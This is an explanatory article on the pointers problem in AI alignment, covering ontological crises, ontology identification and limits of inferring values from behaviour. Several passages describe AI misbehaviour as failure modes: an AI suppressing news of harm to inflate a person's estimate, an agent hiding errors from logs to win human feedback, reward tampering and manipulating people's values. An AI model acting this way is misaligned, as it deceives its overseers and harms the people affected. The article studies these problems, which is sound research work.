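# The Pointers Problem: Human Values as Functions of Variables in Human World Models

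## The problem and the ideas it rests on

The pointers problem is an open question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend. People care about things they never observe directly, such as whether someone else is happy, and know of them only through a mental picture of the world. An AI will have its own picture, which may divide the world up differently. The question is what the things people care about correspond to, either in physical reality or in the AI's picture, and so what it would take for an AI's goal to refer to those things.

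Suppose Anna's friend went missing ten years ago. She wants him to be living happily somewhere, and her wish makes sense even though she will never find out whether he is. If a stranger forged a cheerful letter from him, Anna would feel better but still wouldn't have what she wanted. Wentworth (2020) uses a missing person to make this point in *The Pointers Problem*, the blog post that gave the problem its usual statement.

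Anna uses an internal model, called her world model, to predict what she will observe and what her actions will do. Some of its variables are observables, which she receives directly through her senses, such as the light on her retina or the vibration in her ear. She never observed her friend's happiness this way. Even when he sat across the table from her, she inferred it from his face and from what he said. A variable that someone infers from observables and never observes directly is called a latent variable. Trees, rocks and cars are latent variables too, since only light reaches the eye and the mind infers the objects from it. So are atoms, and Wentworth notes that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

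A world model's ontology is the set of things and properties it treats as existing. Anna's contains people, moods and cities, and quite possibly no quantum fields. Her utility function assigns a number to each possible state of affairs according to how much she values it. The function is an idealization, so she need not have such numbers in her head. It helps distinguish estimated value, which is how good Anna believes things are, from actual value, which is how good they are by her own utility function. The two may differ for the rest of her life where her friend is concerned.

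The standard theory of rational choice allows this. In that theory, an agent maximizes *expected* utility and need not ever learn what the utility turned out to be. Wentworth gives the example of a customer who pays a company to engrave some names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. The customer cares whether the names are on the plaque, but might never know if a technician left them off.

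### Two intuitions that conflict

One intuition is that people value the real state of the world, not their impression of it. For example, Anna cares about her friend and, in a general way, about strangers she will never meet or think about. If an AI tricked her into believing they were all well, it would not have helped any of them.

A goal about impressions is much easier to write down than a goal about the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers defining an agent's goal entirely over its sensory inputs. The set of possible inputs stays the same however much the agent revises its theory of what lies behind them, so the goal always has a meaning. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, has a goal of this kind, since it maximizes the values arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach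 unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings. The reward signal the agent optimizes is only a proxy for what they value, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification*, an agent whose goal is for its webcam to show pictures of diamonds can take over the webcam and feed it those pictures.

The other intuition is that people's values come in the terms of their own world models. People had values long before anyone knew what a quantum field was. Anna could be wrong about all of physics and go on wanting her friend to be happy. So the inputs to her utility function cannot be complete low-level descriptions of the universe. They are high-level things like friends and happiness, and she may be mistaken about which high-level things exist. (Wentworth's stock example is a person who values the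 happiness of ghosts.)

Either intuition would be manageable alone. If Anna valued only her impressions, an AI could in principle get what it needed from her senses and beliefs. If she valued particular arrangements of particles, any sufficiently accurate physics would contain the inputs to her utility function. But she cares about how things really are, and she defines what she wants using concepts that need not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth concludes that talk of values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of data. That seems too strong. The same post later diagnoses failures in which an AI raises a person's estimated value and leaves the actual value low, and Wentworth concedes that this diagnosis presupposes a solution to the problem. A more careful claim would be that such talk has no clear meaning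 until someone says what the person's variables correspond to outside her head.

The difficulty also arises for goals that are easier to define than happiness. De Blanc imagines an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If its model is replaced with a quantum one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. The new model might not include them at all, in which case the agent can't evaluate its goal.

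Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose a goal with an even more precise definition, which is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond is carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they write a utility function that counts carbon atoms as basic objects in the AI's model. Then the AI runs experiments and gets results that only nuclear physics explains. The sensible response would be for the AI to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, plus electrons, and keep making diamond. Yudkowsky called this step utility rebinding and wrote that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. Without one, an agent that can only consider hypotheses about atoms would conclude that it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and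 controls what the agent sees. It would then try to make diamond in that outer universe. Rebinding also takes judgment, because the original goal does not settle whether a crystal of carbon-14, which has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as diamond.

### What "pointer" means

Wentworth asks which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another world model correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. This raises a second question, what "correspond" means, and the answer must be precise enough for someone to build an AI's objective from it.

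The definition says "functions of variables" because one thing in a person's model need not match one thing in a physical description. Temperature is a single number to someone reading a thermometer, but to a physicist it is an average over the motion of a vast number of molecules. A friend's happiness might be a far messier function of the states of his brain and body. The definition includes "another world model" because an AI has no direct access to reality either and plans with its own model. In practice, then, Anna's variables have to be matched to the AI's. *The pointers problem*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, uses a chair as an example. If a model contains a chair and the model is useful, some function maps the chair in the model to the chair in the room, and the problem is to find that function.

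In programming, a pointer is a piece of data that holds the location of other data. Wentworth applies the word to variables in a person's world model, which seem to that person to refer to things in the world. Anna experiences her friend's happiness as a fact about the world that she might be able to learn, rather than as a variable in her model. Her variable works like a pointer, and whatever it stands for in the world, if anything, is its referent. A person can have a usable concept of a perpetual motion machine even though that concept has no referent. The concept of a tree almost certainly has one, because it picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Wentworth argues that even an alien with a radically different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees.

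Pointing also has the everyday sense of pointing with a finger, which shows how hard it is to convey a referent to a machine, even one that exists and that everyone agrees on. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, describes a person who teaches an AI the concept of a strawberry by pressing a button whenever there is a strawberry on a pedestal in front of the AI's webcam. The berry on the pedestal leads the person to see it, judge it to be a strawberry, and press the button. She means to point at the berry, but the concept "whatever gets the button pressed" fits her labels at least as well, and fits them better once she makes a mistake. If she slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, that label fits only the button concept. More intelligence makes this problem worse, because a learner has to understand the person and the button before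 it can form the wrong concept.

Attaching the goal to the AI's model of the world instead of to its camera images only partly avoids the trap. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, considers an AI that learns to build bridges from examples. With the goal attached to its model, playing a video of a bridge to the camera no longer counts as building one. But the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "the situations that humans labeled as bridge-building for this system" will always fit the training examples at least as well as the intended one. More examples cannot rule it out, because a trainer would have to label the same case both positive and negative. Demski tentatively suggests having people judge the AI's hypotheses as well, for instance by classifying imaginary cases in worlds with no human labelers. That requires the AI to explain its model in terms people understand,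 which is difficult.

### Where the problem came from

The idea is older than its name. In 2011, de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, introduced the term "ontological crisis" for what an agent faces when it replaces the world model in which its goal was defined, and sketched one way to translate the goal into the new model. From 2015, Yudkowsky discussed the same difficulty in pages about diamonds and strawberries on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. In November 2020, Wentworth borrowed the word "pointers" from Demski's posts on "stable pointers to value", the second of which appeared in February 2018. Wentworth's version concerns a person and a would-be helper, rather than a single agent changing its world model, and rests on a simple formal model of a person whose utility depends on latent variables. A reviewer on LessWrong judged the question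 important but "not that novel", which is fair, though de Blanc's agent knows its own old model, while an AI has to infer the person's from outside. Demski published a clarification in January 2021 because readers kept interpreting Wentworth's post as being about different problems. *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes* (Zarncke, 2026) still lists the problem as open, under value learning.

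### Related problems

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski distinguishes several difficulties that are easy to confuse, and sees Goodhart's law as underlying all of them. Here the law is the claim that an approximation of what people value is almost never good enough once something optimizes it hard, so a roughly correct pointer may not be much use.

**Limited human evaluation.** Nobody can inspect a whole universe, so the options that look best to people are not reliably the best ones. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower when mass graves appear in the news but doesn't notice killings that no picture shows, so the AI learns that people prefer massacres to go unreported. Various proposals try to define what a person would say with more time or more help, for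 example after hearing two AIs debate the question. People evaluate their own values imprecisely, but it is hard to say what a more precise evaluation would be.

Engineers cannot write human values out in full. They would have to give the AI a much smaller specification, or **compressed pointer**, that leads it to learn those values properly, so that it aims to cooperate with people before it knows much about them.

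**Identifying values from data.** Even unlimited observations of a person's behavior do not determine her values. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, that a learner that favors simpler explanations can still infer the exact opposite of the person's values. Wentworth adds that the problem remains even if the person is ideally rational. Her choices may never noticeably affect the happiness of some people, in which case observing those choices would not show how much she cares about them.

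**Ontology mismatch.** Even if researchers had extracted a person's values and beliefs perfectly, an AI could not optimize those values if they were written in terms that its own model lacks. Demski takes this to be Wentworth's main subject, and illustrates it with depression. People speak of depression as one underlying condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI might model every one of those links and have no variable for depression. If people ask it to get rid of depression, it should not try to convince them that depression is gone, but if it falls back on their cruder model, it will lose the understanding that made it useful. Demski traces the problem to how the mind treats latent variables. It adopts one as a practical tool, because it makes predictions simpler or faster, and then treats it as something real and values it.

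**Manipulation.** An AI with the right goal in the right terms may still be unsure what people want, and changing their values could be easier than satisfying them. For example, it might talk Anna out of caring about her friend. Demski calls this the hard version of wireheading (an agent seizing control of its own reward signal). Demski considers it mostly independent of ontology mismatch, although a poor fix for the mismatch could increase the incentive to manipulate.

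Finding the right variable is also a different task from making an AI care about it, and as the LessWrong entry notes, either can fail while the other succeeds. An engineer might know exactly which part of an AI's model represents whether Anna's friend is happy and still have no way to train the AI to act for his sake.

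## The argument: values take unobserved variables as inputs

To show where the difficulty comes from, Wentworth builds a small formal model of a person as an ideal reasoner, who never makes a mistake about probability and always picks the option she expects to be best. Nobody is like that, but the idealization rules out human irrationality as the cause of any trouble an AI has getting at this person's values.

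### A person as a Bayesian agent

Anna's world model is a causal graph, which is a set of variables, written X, with arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. One arrow might run from her friend's health to his happiness, and another from his happiness to the tone of his letters. The graph also includes the probability of each variable's values given its causes. Anna is Bayesian, meaning she starts with probabilities for everything in the graph and revises them by the rules of probability whenever she observes something.

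One of the variables, A, is her own action. She picks the action a that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

Here u is her utility function, and E averages u over all the ways things might be, weighted by how probable she considers each. The term do(A = a) means that she sets A to a by her own choice, rather than learning its value. For example, an open umbrella is good evidence of rain, but opening one does not make it rain.

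All this is textbook decision theory. *The Pointers Problem* adds that most of the variables in X are latent and that u is mostly a function of those, so Anna can't compute u(X), only its expectation. Her world model therefore supplies both the probabilities and the variables that u is a function of. Someone with better information could correct the probabilities without changing her values, but replacing the variables requires deciding what u should be a function of instead.

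### Lazy evaluation

If Anna cares about everyone's happiness, u must take the happiness of every person on Earth as an input. She has never heard of most of these people, so the formula seems to require more knowledge than she has.

Wentworth answers with an idea from programming called lazy evaluation, in which a program works out a value only when a later step needs it. A few lines of code can define an infinite list this way, because they contain a rule for producing entries and the computer produces only those someone asks for. A mind needs something similar because it has to fit inside the world it models. Anna can apply her general idea of what people are like to any resident of Mumbai without keeping a list of residents.

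Her utility function can be lazy too. Suppose that

u(X) = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ)

where X₁ is the happiness of person 1, and so on, and that Anna faces a choice that affects only person 3. Every other term stays the same whatever she does and drops out when she compares her options. She only has to estimate f(X₃) for each option. Most of her choices make no difference that she could predict to a given stranger in Mumbai, so she can go her whole life without thinking about him, and his happiness is still one of the things she values. (Real values are surely less tidy than a sum. The argument only needs Anna to be able to work out how u differs between her options without working out u itself.)

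### The dilemma for an AI

Suppose an AI has Anna's exact utility function and must choose actions that maximize expected utility. It can calculate that expectation using either Anna's world model or its own.

If the AI uses its own model, it predicts well but may run into ontology mismatch, as in Demski's example of depression. If it uses Anna's model, it has every input to u but predicts no better than she does. Suppose a villager in 1700 wants her son to be free of the ague, a shivering fever that she blames on bad air from the marsh. An AI restricted to her model would burn herbs to sweeten the air and ignore the mosquitoes that spread the disease. Engineers can improve the AI's model but, as Wentworth points out, they can't choose the human's.

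There is a tempting compromise. The AI could use its own model to predict what the person will observe, and her model to work out what she would conclude from it. For each action a, it would compute

E_AI[ E_H[u(X) | o] | do(a) ]

where o is what she observes, E_H is an average under the human's model and E_AI is an average under the AI's. Every term in this formula has a meaning, and the AI keeps its predictive power. But the formula gives estimated value, and an AI that maximizes it will sometimes make things worse in order to make them look better.

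### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Anna cares whether the people in a distant region are safe, so u is 1 if they are and 0 if they are not. She starts out giving their safety a probability of 0.8. Her only evidence is the news. She thinks that if they came to harm, there would be a 0.9 chance of a report. She also knows that there are no false reports, so a report would bring her estimate down to 0. If she hears nothing, Bayes' rule takes it up to

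0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.976

An AI can either protect the people or suppress the news. If it protects them, they are safe with probability 0.95. The chance of a report is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so Anna hears nothing with probability 0.955, and her estimate averages 0.955 × 0.976 = 0.932. If the AI suppresses the news, the people are safe with probability only 0.60, but harm has a 1 percent chance of reaching the news. Anna hears nothing with probability 0.996, and her estimate averages 0.972.

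| | Protect people | Suppress news |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that people are safe (expected actual value) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Probability of a news report | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Anna's average estimate (expected estimated value) | 0.932 | 0.972 |

An AI that maximizes Anna's estimate suppresses the news. This is Wentworth's example of the AI that learned to keep massacres out of the papers, with numbers added. What happens in the region affects Anna's estimate only through the chance of a report, so suppression would still produce the higher estimate, 0.966, even if it meant certain harm to everyone there.

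Anna goes wrong because she interprets silence as if nobody had tampered with the news. If she knew what the AI was doing, her estimate would start at 0.60, silence would barely raise it (to 0.602), and it would average exactly 0.60. Protection would then score higher. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that average estimates match actual values whenever a person knows the AI's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its effects, though it calls this case unrealistic.

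Lang and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people compare samples of an AI's behavior and the training rewards what they prefer. In one example, an AI agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can run a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the person isn't suspicious enough of a log with no errors, the agent learns to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues also prove that whenever the behavior that looks best isn't actually the best, training produces at least one of two faults. The AI may cause people to overestimate it more than the best behavior would, or it may give up real value to stop them from underestimating it. They compare the second fault to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and has no time left to plan the next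 step.

One remedy is to model what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that evaluators praised for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the designers know that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the praise as praise for grasping. A method that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best behavior in three of four toy settings where ordinary training never found it.

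Even if the AI knows exactly how Anna forms beliefs, it can't determine her values from her feedback alone. Her rating of silence is a weighted average, 0.976 times the value of safety plus 0.024 times the value of unreported harm. If safety is worth 1 and unreported harm 0, the rating is 0.976. If safety is worth 0 and unreported harm 40, it is also 0.976. Her feedback fits both, but an AI acting on the second set of values would cause as much unreported harm as it could. The ambiguity disappears if we assume that harm is equally bad whether or not anyone reports it. Her reaction to actual reports then determines the value of harm, and her rating of silence determines the value of safety. Lang and colleagues describe exactly which ambiguities remain in general, and Lang and Forré give conditions under which none do. But those conditions require a good model of the person's beliefs, and they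 acknowledge that nobody has even a list of the features people use to judge an AI's behavior.

### Ranking actions instead of outcomes

The AI could instead ask Anna about the actions themselves rather than the news. Offered "protect the people" and "suppress the news", she would choose protection, which is the right result in this example. In Wentworth's terms, the AI would then maximize E[u(X) | do(AI's action)] with the expectation taken under Anna's model, the only model in which u has a meaning.

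That works here because both actions have plain names in her model and she can see where each one leads. Wentworth argues that it fails if any of these conditions is not met. An AI's plan may have more consequences than a person can trace, or the person may trace them incorrectly. The action may also not exist in the person's model. Someone in the Middle Ages, for example, could not have ranked a proposal to edit a gene. Suppose the AI describes its plan to suppress the news as "reassign the frequencies of these transmitters". The description is true, but Anna might well approve the plan because nothing in her model connects those frequencies to people coming to harm unnoticed.

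Accuracy is especially hard to judge, because people normally test a model against what they observe. Two models could predict every news bulletin equally well but differ on whether the people in the region are safe. Anna's values depend only on the point where the models differ, and no bulletin can show her which model is right. To rank actions, she would also have to predict the consequences of the AI's plans, which is what she needed the AI for.

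### What behavior leaves open

Instead of asking Anna what she values, the AI could try to infer it from what she does. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have long had their own version. It can work well on narrow tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a model of travelers' preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. But a mapping company has information on most of what matters to a traveler, such as traffic, distance and hills.

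Lazy evaluation explains why Anna's choices provide no evidence about her concern for people they never affect. The terms for those people drop out of every comparison she makes. If her concern for a prisoner in a closed country were a hundred times greater, or had the opposite sign, she would act the same. A vote or a donation may give her a little influence, and her choices then provide a little evidence. If she gives ten dollars to one of fifty charities, an observer learns which one she ranked first but nothing about how she ranked the others.

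De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers a partial answer. He has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, so his behavior has never shown that he wouldn't want one there. Anyone could still guess it, and he is just as confident that a person he has never met wouldn't want one either. People want many things because they lead to other things they want, so an observer can infer a person's values from her other values as well as from her behavior. In his formula, the value of an outcome to a person is how much she values it for its own sake, plus the value of the changes it makes, according to her world model, to the probabilities of other things she values.

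This must be right about scorpions, and it greatly reduces how much an AI would have to observe. It helps less with the prisoner. Anna doesn't value his happiness as a means to anything, so the AI would have to guess that she feels about him roughly as she does about people she can affect. The guess is sensible, but the AI can't confirm it from her behavior. The formula also uses her world model, so the AI needs to know her beliefs before it can work out her values.

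Anna's behavior can't even show whether she cares about latent variables at all. Let v(o, a) = E_H[u(X) | o, do(a)] be the utility she would expect after doing a and observing o. Averaging v over everything she might observe gives the expected utility of a, so an agent who cared only about its own actions and observations, and valued them by v, would make every choice that Anna makes. But an AI with more power and better information than Anna would act differently depending on whether it learned u or v. In the worked example, v is 0.976 for silence and 0 for a report, so an AI that learned v would suppress the news, while one that learned u would protect the people.

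Values are also hard to infer from behavior because behavior depends on beliefs too. Rawat and Rust make this point by counting. For someone with two possible actions in each of ten situations, a complete record of how often she takes each action contains ten independent numbers, but describing her values, her beliefs about what leads to what, and her patience takes roughly two hundred. Researchers supply the missing information with assumptions. They often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which lets them learn much more about values from choices. They can also assume the values and infer the beliefs. With professional tennis players, for example, they assume that the server wants to win the game and infer what the server believes about each type of serve. If Rawat and Rust are right that an observer needs such assumptions, Anna is a hard case, because her beliefs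 about the distant region are wrong in the respect that matters.

Her behavior may not reveal her beliefs either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this problem for AI agents, though the mathematics applies to anyone who acts on a causal model. They assume an agent that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in a familiar setting, and an observer who sees those decisions, their results and even the resulting utility. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also matters, and then a new drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the past data. In one model, the first treatment now succeeds 20 percent of the time and the second 80 percent, so the agent would choose the second. In the other, the figures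 are 80 and 40 percent, so it would choose the first. They also prove when an observer can rule out a decision, so behavior is informative, but in this example it rules out neither treatment.

So far Anna has been perfectly rational. The result by Armstrong that Demski cites drops that assumption, and the problem gets much worse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behavior and contains all her biases. The observer sees only the behavior, and any reward function fits it, because some planner turns that function into exactly what she does. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behavior. An AI that assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot avoid the risk of serious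 error. Whatever it does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

A preference for simpler explanations usually helps learners get around results like this, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't here. Suppose Anna takes the stairs every morning. She may like exercise and plan well. She may dislike exercise and have a planner that reliably picks whatever she likes least, an explanation that is longer by little more than two minus signs. Or she may want nothing and follow a list of habits. Any full explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behavior, and the list contains hardly anything else, so no explanation can be much shorter than the list. The true explanation is probably longer, since it has to specify each of her biases and how strong it is. That is a conjecture, but the reversed explanation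 is enough by itself to show that a preference for simplicity can't reliably identify what Anna wants. The whole argument depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language.

This is a separate problem from Wentworth's. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer a complete and correct description of the environment and define reward over its states, so the person and the observer share an ontology. An AI that solved the pointers problem still might not know whether Anna likes the stairs, and an AI observing a perfectly rational Anna would still face the pointers problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Observed behavior cannot supply these assumptions, however much of it there is. People must already share many of them, since they constantly judge one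 another's wants and mistakes and often agree.

A language model trained on human writing might pick up such assumptions. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested which ones nine widely used models applied by default. Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who always took the option with a certain value and a certain surface feature, such as avoiding harm and formal language. The researchers then swapped the pairing and asked which option the user would choose. On average, the models followed the value only 30 percent of the time, and telling them to do so raised the figure but left it below half. The user's choices fit both patterns equally well, so the models had to rely on an assumption, and they usually assumed that the user cared about the surface feature. They may still have the concept of harm, since the test shows only that they usually didn't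 take it to be what the user cared about.

### Objections to the model

The most obvious objection is that people are not utility maximizers. Anna may have no preference between two futures for her friend, one safer and one freer, and yet not consider them equally good. Wentworth agrees that human values are probably a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth replies that such a ranking amounts to a committee of utility maximizers that prefers one option to another only when every member does. One member of Anna's committee might put safety first and another freedom, but each member's utility function still takes her friend's life, a latent variable, as an input. The reply seems sound for incomplete preferences.

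It is less persuasive to someone who doubts that a person has one definite set of values. A physical system can appear to have different goals depending on how finely an observer describes it. Wentworth answers with the example of a robot whose code contains a utility function. An engineer could describe the robot as circuits or as software and infer different goals, but "the function I wrote into the robot" would still refer to one thing. Nobody wrote Anna's utility function anywhere, though, so her case may have no equally definite thing to refer to. This would hardly make an AI's task easier, because the AI would have to choose a description of her values as well as translate it.

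Some of the argument also predates the post, both in de Blanc's work and in econometrics, where researchers knew by the 1990s that choices alone do not determine preferences. In his own review of the post, Wentworth makes the more modest and fair claim that it uses ordinary Bayesian agents to express a problem people had found hard even to state.

The review that called the question "not that novel" was by Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher. Her main criticism of *The Pointers Problem* is that its model leaves out learning. In her view, Anna has a prior, a spread of probability over many hypotheses about the world that she shifts as she learns, rather than a fixed world model that could simply be wrong. This weakens one side of the dilemma. An AI that started from Anna's prior could move beyond her current opinions by learning from observations she never made and calculations she could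 not do. Starting from the prior of the villager of 1700, it could conclude that mosquitoes spread the fever, provided the villager gave that idea any probability at all. The flaws in the villager's present model would then matter much less. But as Kosoy says, someone still has to explain how a single utility function can apply to every hypothesis in the prior, including those that describe the world in different terms. Her review sketches a construction for this, in which each hypothesis comes with a map back to the terms the utility function uses.

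## Carrying a value function from one world model to another

An AI that knew Anna's utility function exactly would still need a way to apply it to states in the AI's own world model. In the 2011 paper on ontological crises, de Blanc worked out a method for a simpler case, where one agent replaces its world model and wants to keep its goal.

### Translating new states into old ones

When an agent replaces its old model, O₀, with a new one, O₁, its utility function U still accepts only states of O₀. The agent therefore needs a translation map, φ, that turns each state of O₁ into a state of O₀, so that it can give a new state s the value U(φ(s)). The map runs from new to old because a map from old to new would leave the agent with no value for a new state that matches nothing in the old model.

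Some new states have no single counterpart. De Blanc therefore makes φ stochastic, meaning that it gives a probability for each old state instead of picking one. The value of s is then an average:

U(φ(s)) = Σᵢ φ(i | s) U(i)

If s corresponds to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, its value is 7.

Choosing φ is the hard part. The models in the paper are small, with a finite set of hidden states. When the agent takes an action x, the model moves to another state with probabilities given by a matrix Tˣ, and each state produces observations with probabilities given by a matrix A. Both models have the same actions and observations, because the agent's body hasn't changed. The map φ must depend only on how the models behave, so it doesn't matter if both have a state labeled "carbon".

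Each model should be able to simulate the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict where a step to the left would take it. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate its current state into the old model with φ, make the prediction there, and translate the result back with a reverse map, ψ. The two predictions should be close, and the same should hold when the agent uses the new model to make predictions for the old one. A state and its translation should also lead the agent to expect the same observations.

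The measure of closeness is Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution and Q an approximation of it, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero when the two agree. If P is certain of an outcome and Q gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is log 2, or one bit. If Q gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The best φ and ψ are the pair that minimizes

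Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

(The formula printed in the paper multiplies the observation matrices in a way their sizes don't allow, so the last two terms follow its description in words.)

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so squares 2 and 3 look the same. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. Most people would still tell it to go to the right end. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one square short because the corridor is longer than expected.

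The program searched for good maps by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the score. This was the best φ from ten runs:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows which old squares a new square corresponds to. The goal gives old square 4 a value of 1 and the others 0, so the translated values are the bottom row. The right-hand end of the longer corridor gets 1 and every other square gets 0, as it should.

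That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. Suppose it had instead wanted to stand on old square 2. The values would then come from the second row, and the new middle square would get about 0.5. The agent would still go to new square 2 if it could, but it would rate the middle square about as highly as a coin flip between squares 2 and 4, although nothing in the original goal implied this rating.

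More searching wouldn't remove the blur, because the two steps from the middle square imply different matches. A step left leads to new square 2, which matches old square 2, so the middle square should match old square 3. A step right leads to new square 4, which matches old square 3, so the middle square should match old square 2. With the paper's ψ, choosing either match alone would bring an infinite penalty, because the old model would predict that one of these steps ends at a wall. Dividing the probability between them gives the correct prediction a probability of about 0.36 in each direction, which is a poor fit but keeps the penalty finite. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true of the end squares, but the middle square comes back as itself only 28 percent of the time.

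A goal of standing at neither end carries over almost unchanged. Its values are the sum of the second and third rows, which gives the middle square 0.999. So the blur affects only goals that depend on a difference the agent can't see, and human values include many such goals.

### Ontology identification

The corridor's designer can read both models, since every state is on a list. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles that programmers face without that advantage, using the example of an AI built to make diamonds. The first is an unknown substrate, meaning that programmers may not know what the thing they value is ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but there may be something underneath quarks. The second is an unknown representation, meaning that even programmers who knew all of physics might not know how to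 find a diamond inside the AI's model.

AIXI, the idealized agent from the first section, shows how serious the second obstacle can be. Its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its inputs. A programmer can read the predictions, because they have the same format as the webcam's output. Such a program may well contain a detailed simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for getting the number of diamonds out of it, and without one φ can't be applied. Arbital suggests limiting the AI to hypotheses in a form that programmers know how to search, while keeping that form general enough to express any prediction a program could make.

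Changes in how an AI represents the world will probably cause trouble long before changes in its understanding of physics do. An AI would think about an airplane's wings when working on lift and about atoms when working on chemistry, rather than model the whole airplane atom by atom. It might well find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without learning anything new about matter.

A translation can also settle a moral question by accident. Arbital's example is chimpanzees. Someone who thinks of people as indivisible wholes may never have to decide whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once he thinks of minds as made of parts and abilities, he finds that chimpanzees have some of them, and any redefinition of "person" in those terms has to include or exclude chimpanzees. A map that minimized the divergence would decide this by which match predicts better, but predictive accuracy is no reason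 to care about chimpanzees more or less.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers several problems that need different solutions. Some involve a change in granularity, as when physicists explain atoms by smaller particles, and a map between states is a natural response. In others, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. For example, a robot that moved from a culture where pointing a finger is neutral to one where it is very rude could offend people even if it still represented the gesture perfectly.

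### Fixing a loose model in advance

In the construction from Kosoy's review of Wentworth's post, the agent starts with a loose model that contains the things its utility function is about. It considers a hypothesis only if the hypothesis comes with a map back to that model, so the designer doesn't have to look for a map after a new model arrives.

Kosoy calls the loose model the ontological model. For each state and action, it gives a set of permitted probability distributions over what happens next, rather than just one. A hypothesis can have many more states and much more definite laws, and it includes a map from its states to those of the ontological model. The map must take the hypothesis's starting state to the ontological model's starting state, and the hypothesis's predictions, once mapped, must stay within what the ontological model permits. Each state in the hypothesis then has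 the utility of the state it maps to. This again composes U with a map, but here the map is part of the hypothesis from the beginning.

In the corridor, the loose model could have three states: left end, right end and in between. Its only rule would be that a step right from in between either leaves the agent in between or takes it to the right end. Corridors of four, five or a thousand squares all fit this model, and the goal of reaching the right end has an exact meaning in each. The agent never has an ontological crisis because it never gives up the model that defines its goal.

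But someone has to choose the loose model. The three-state version is too loose to express the goal of standing on square 2. If the model is too specific, the agent ends up like Yudkowsky's diamond maker, which could consider only hypotheses about atoms. Kosoy also leaves open what an agent can expect to learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ on the things the agent values.

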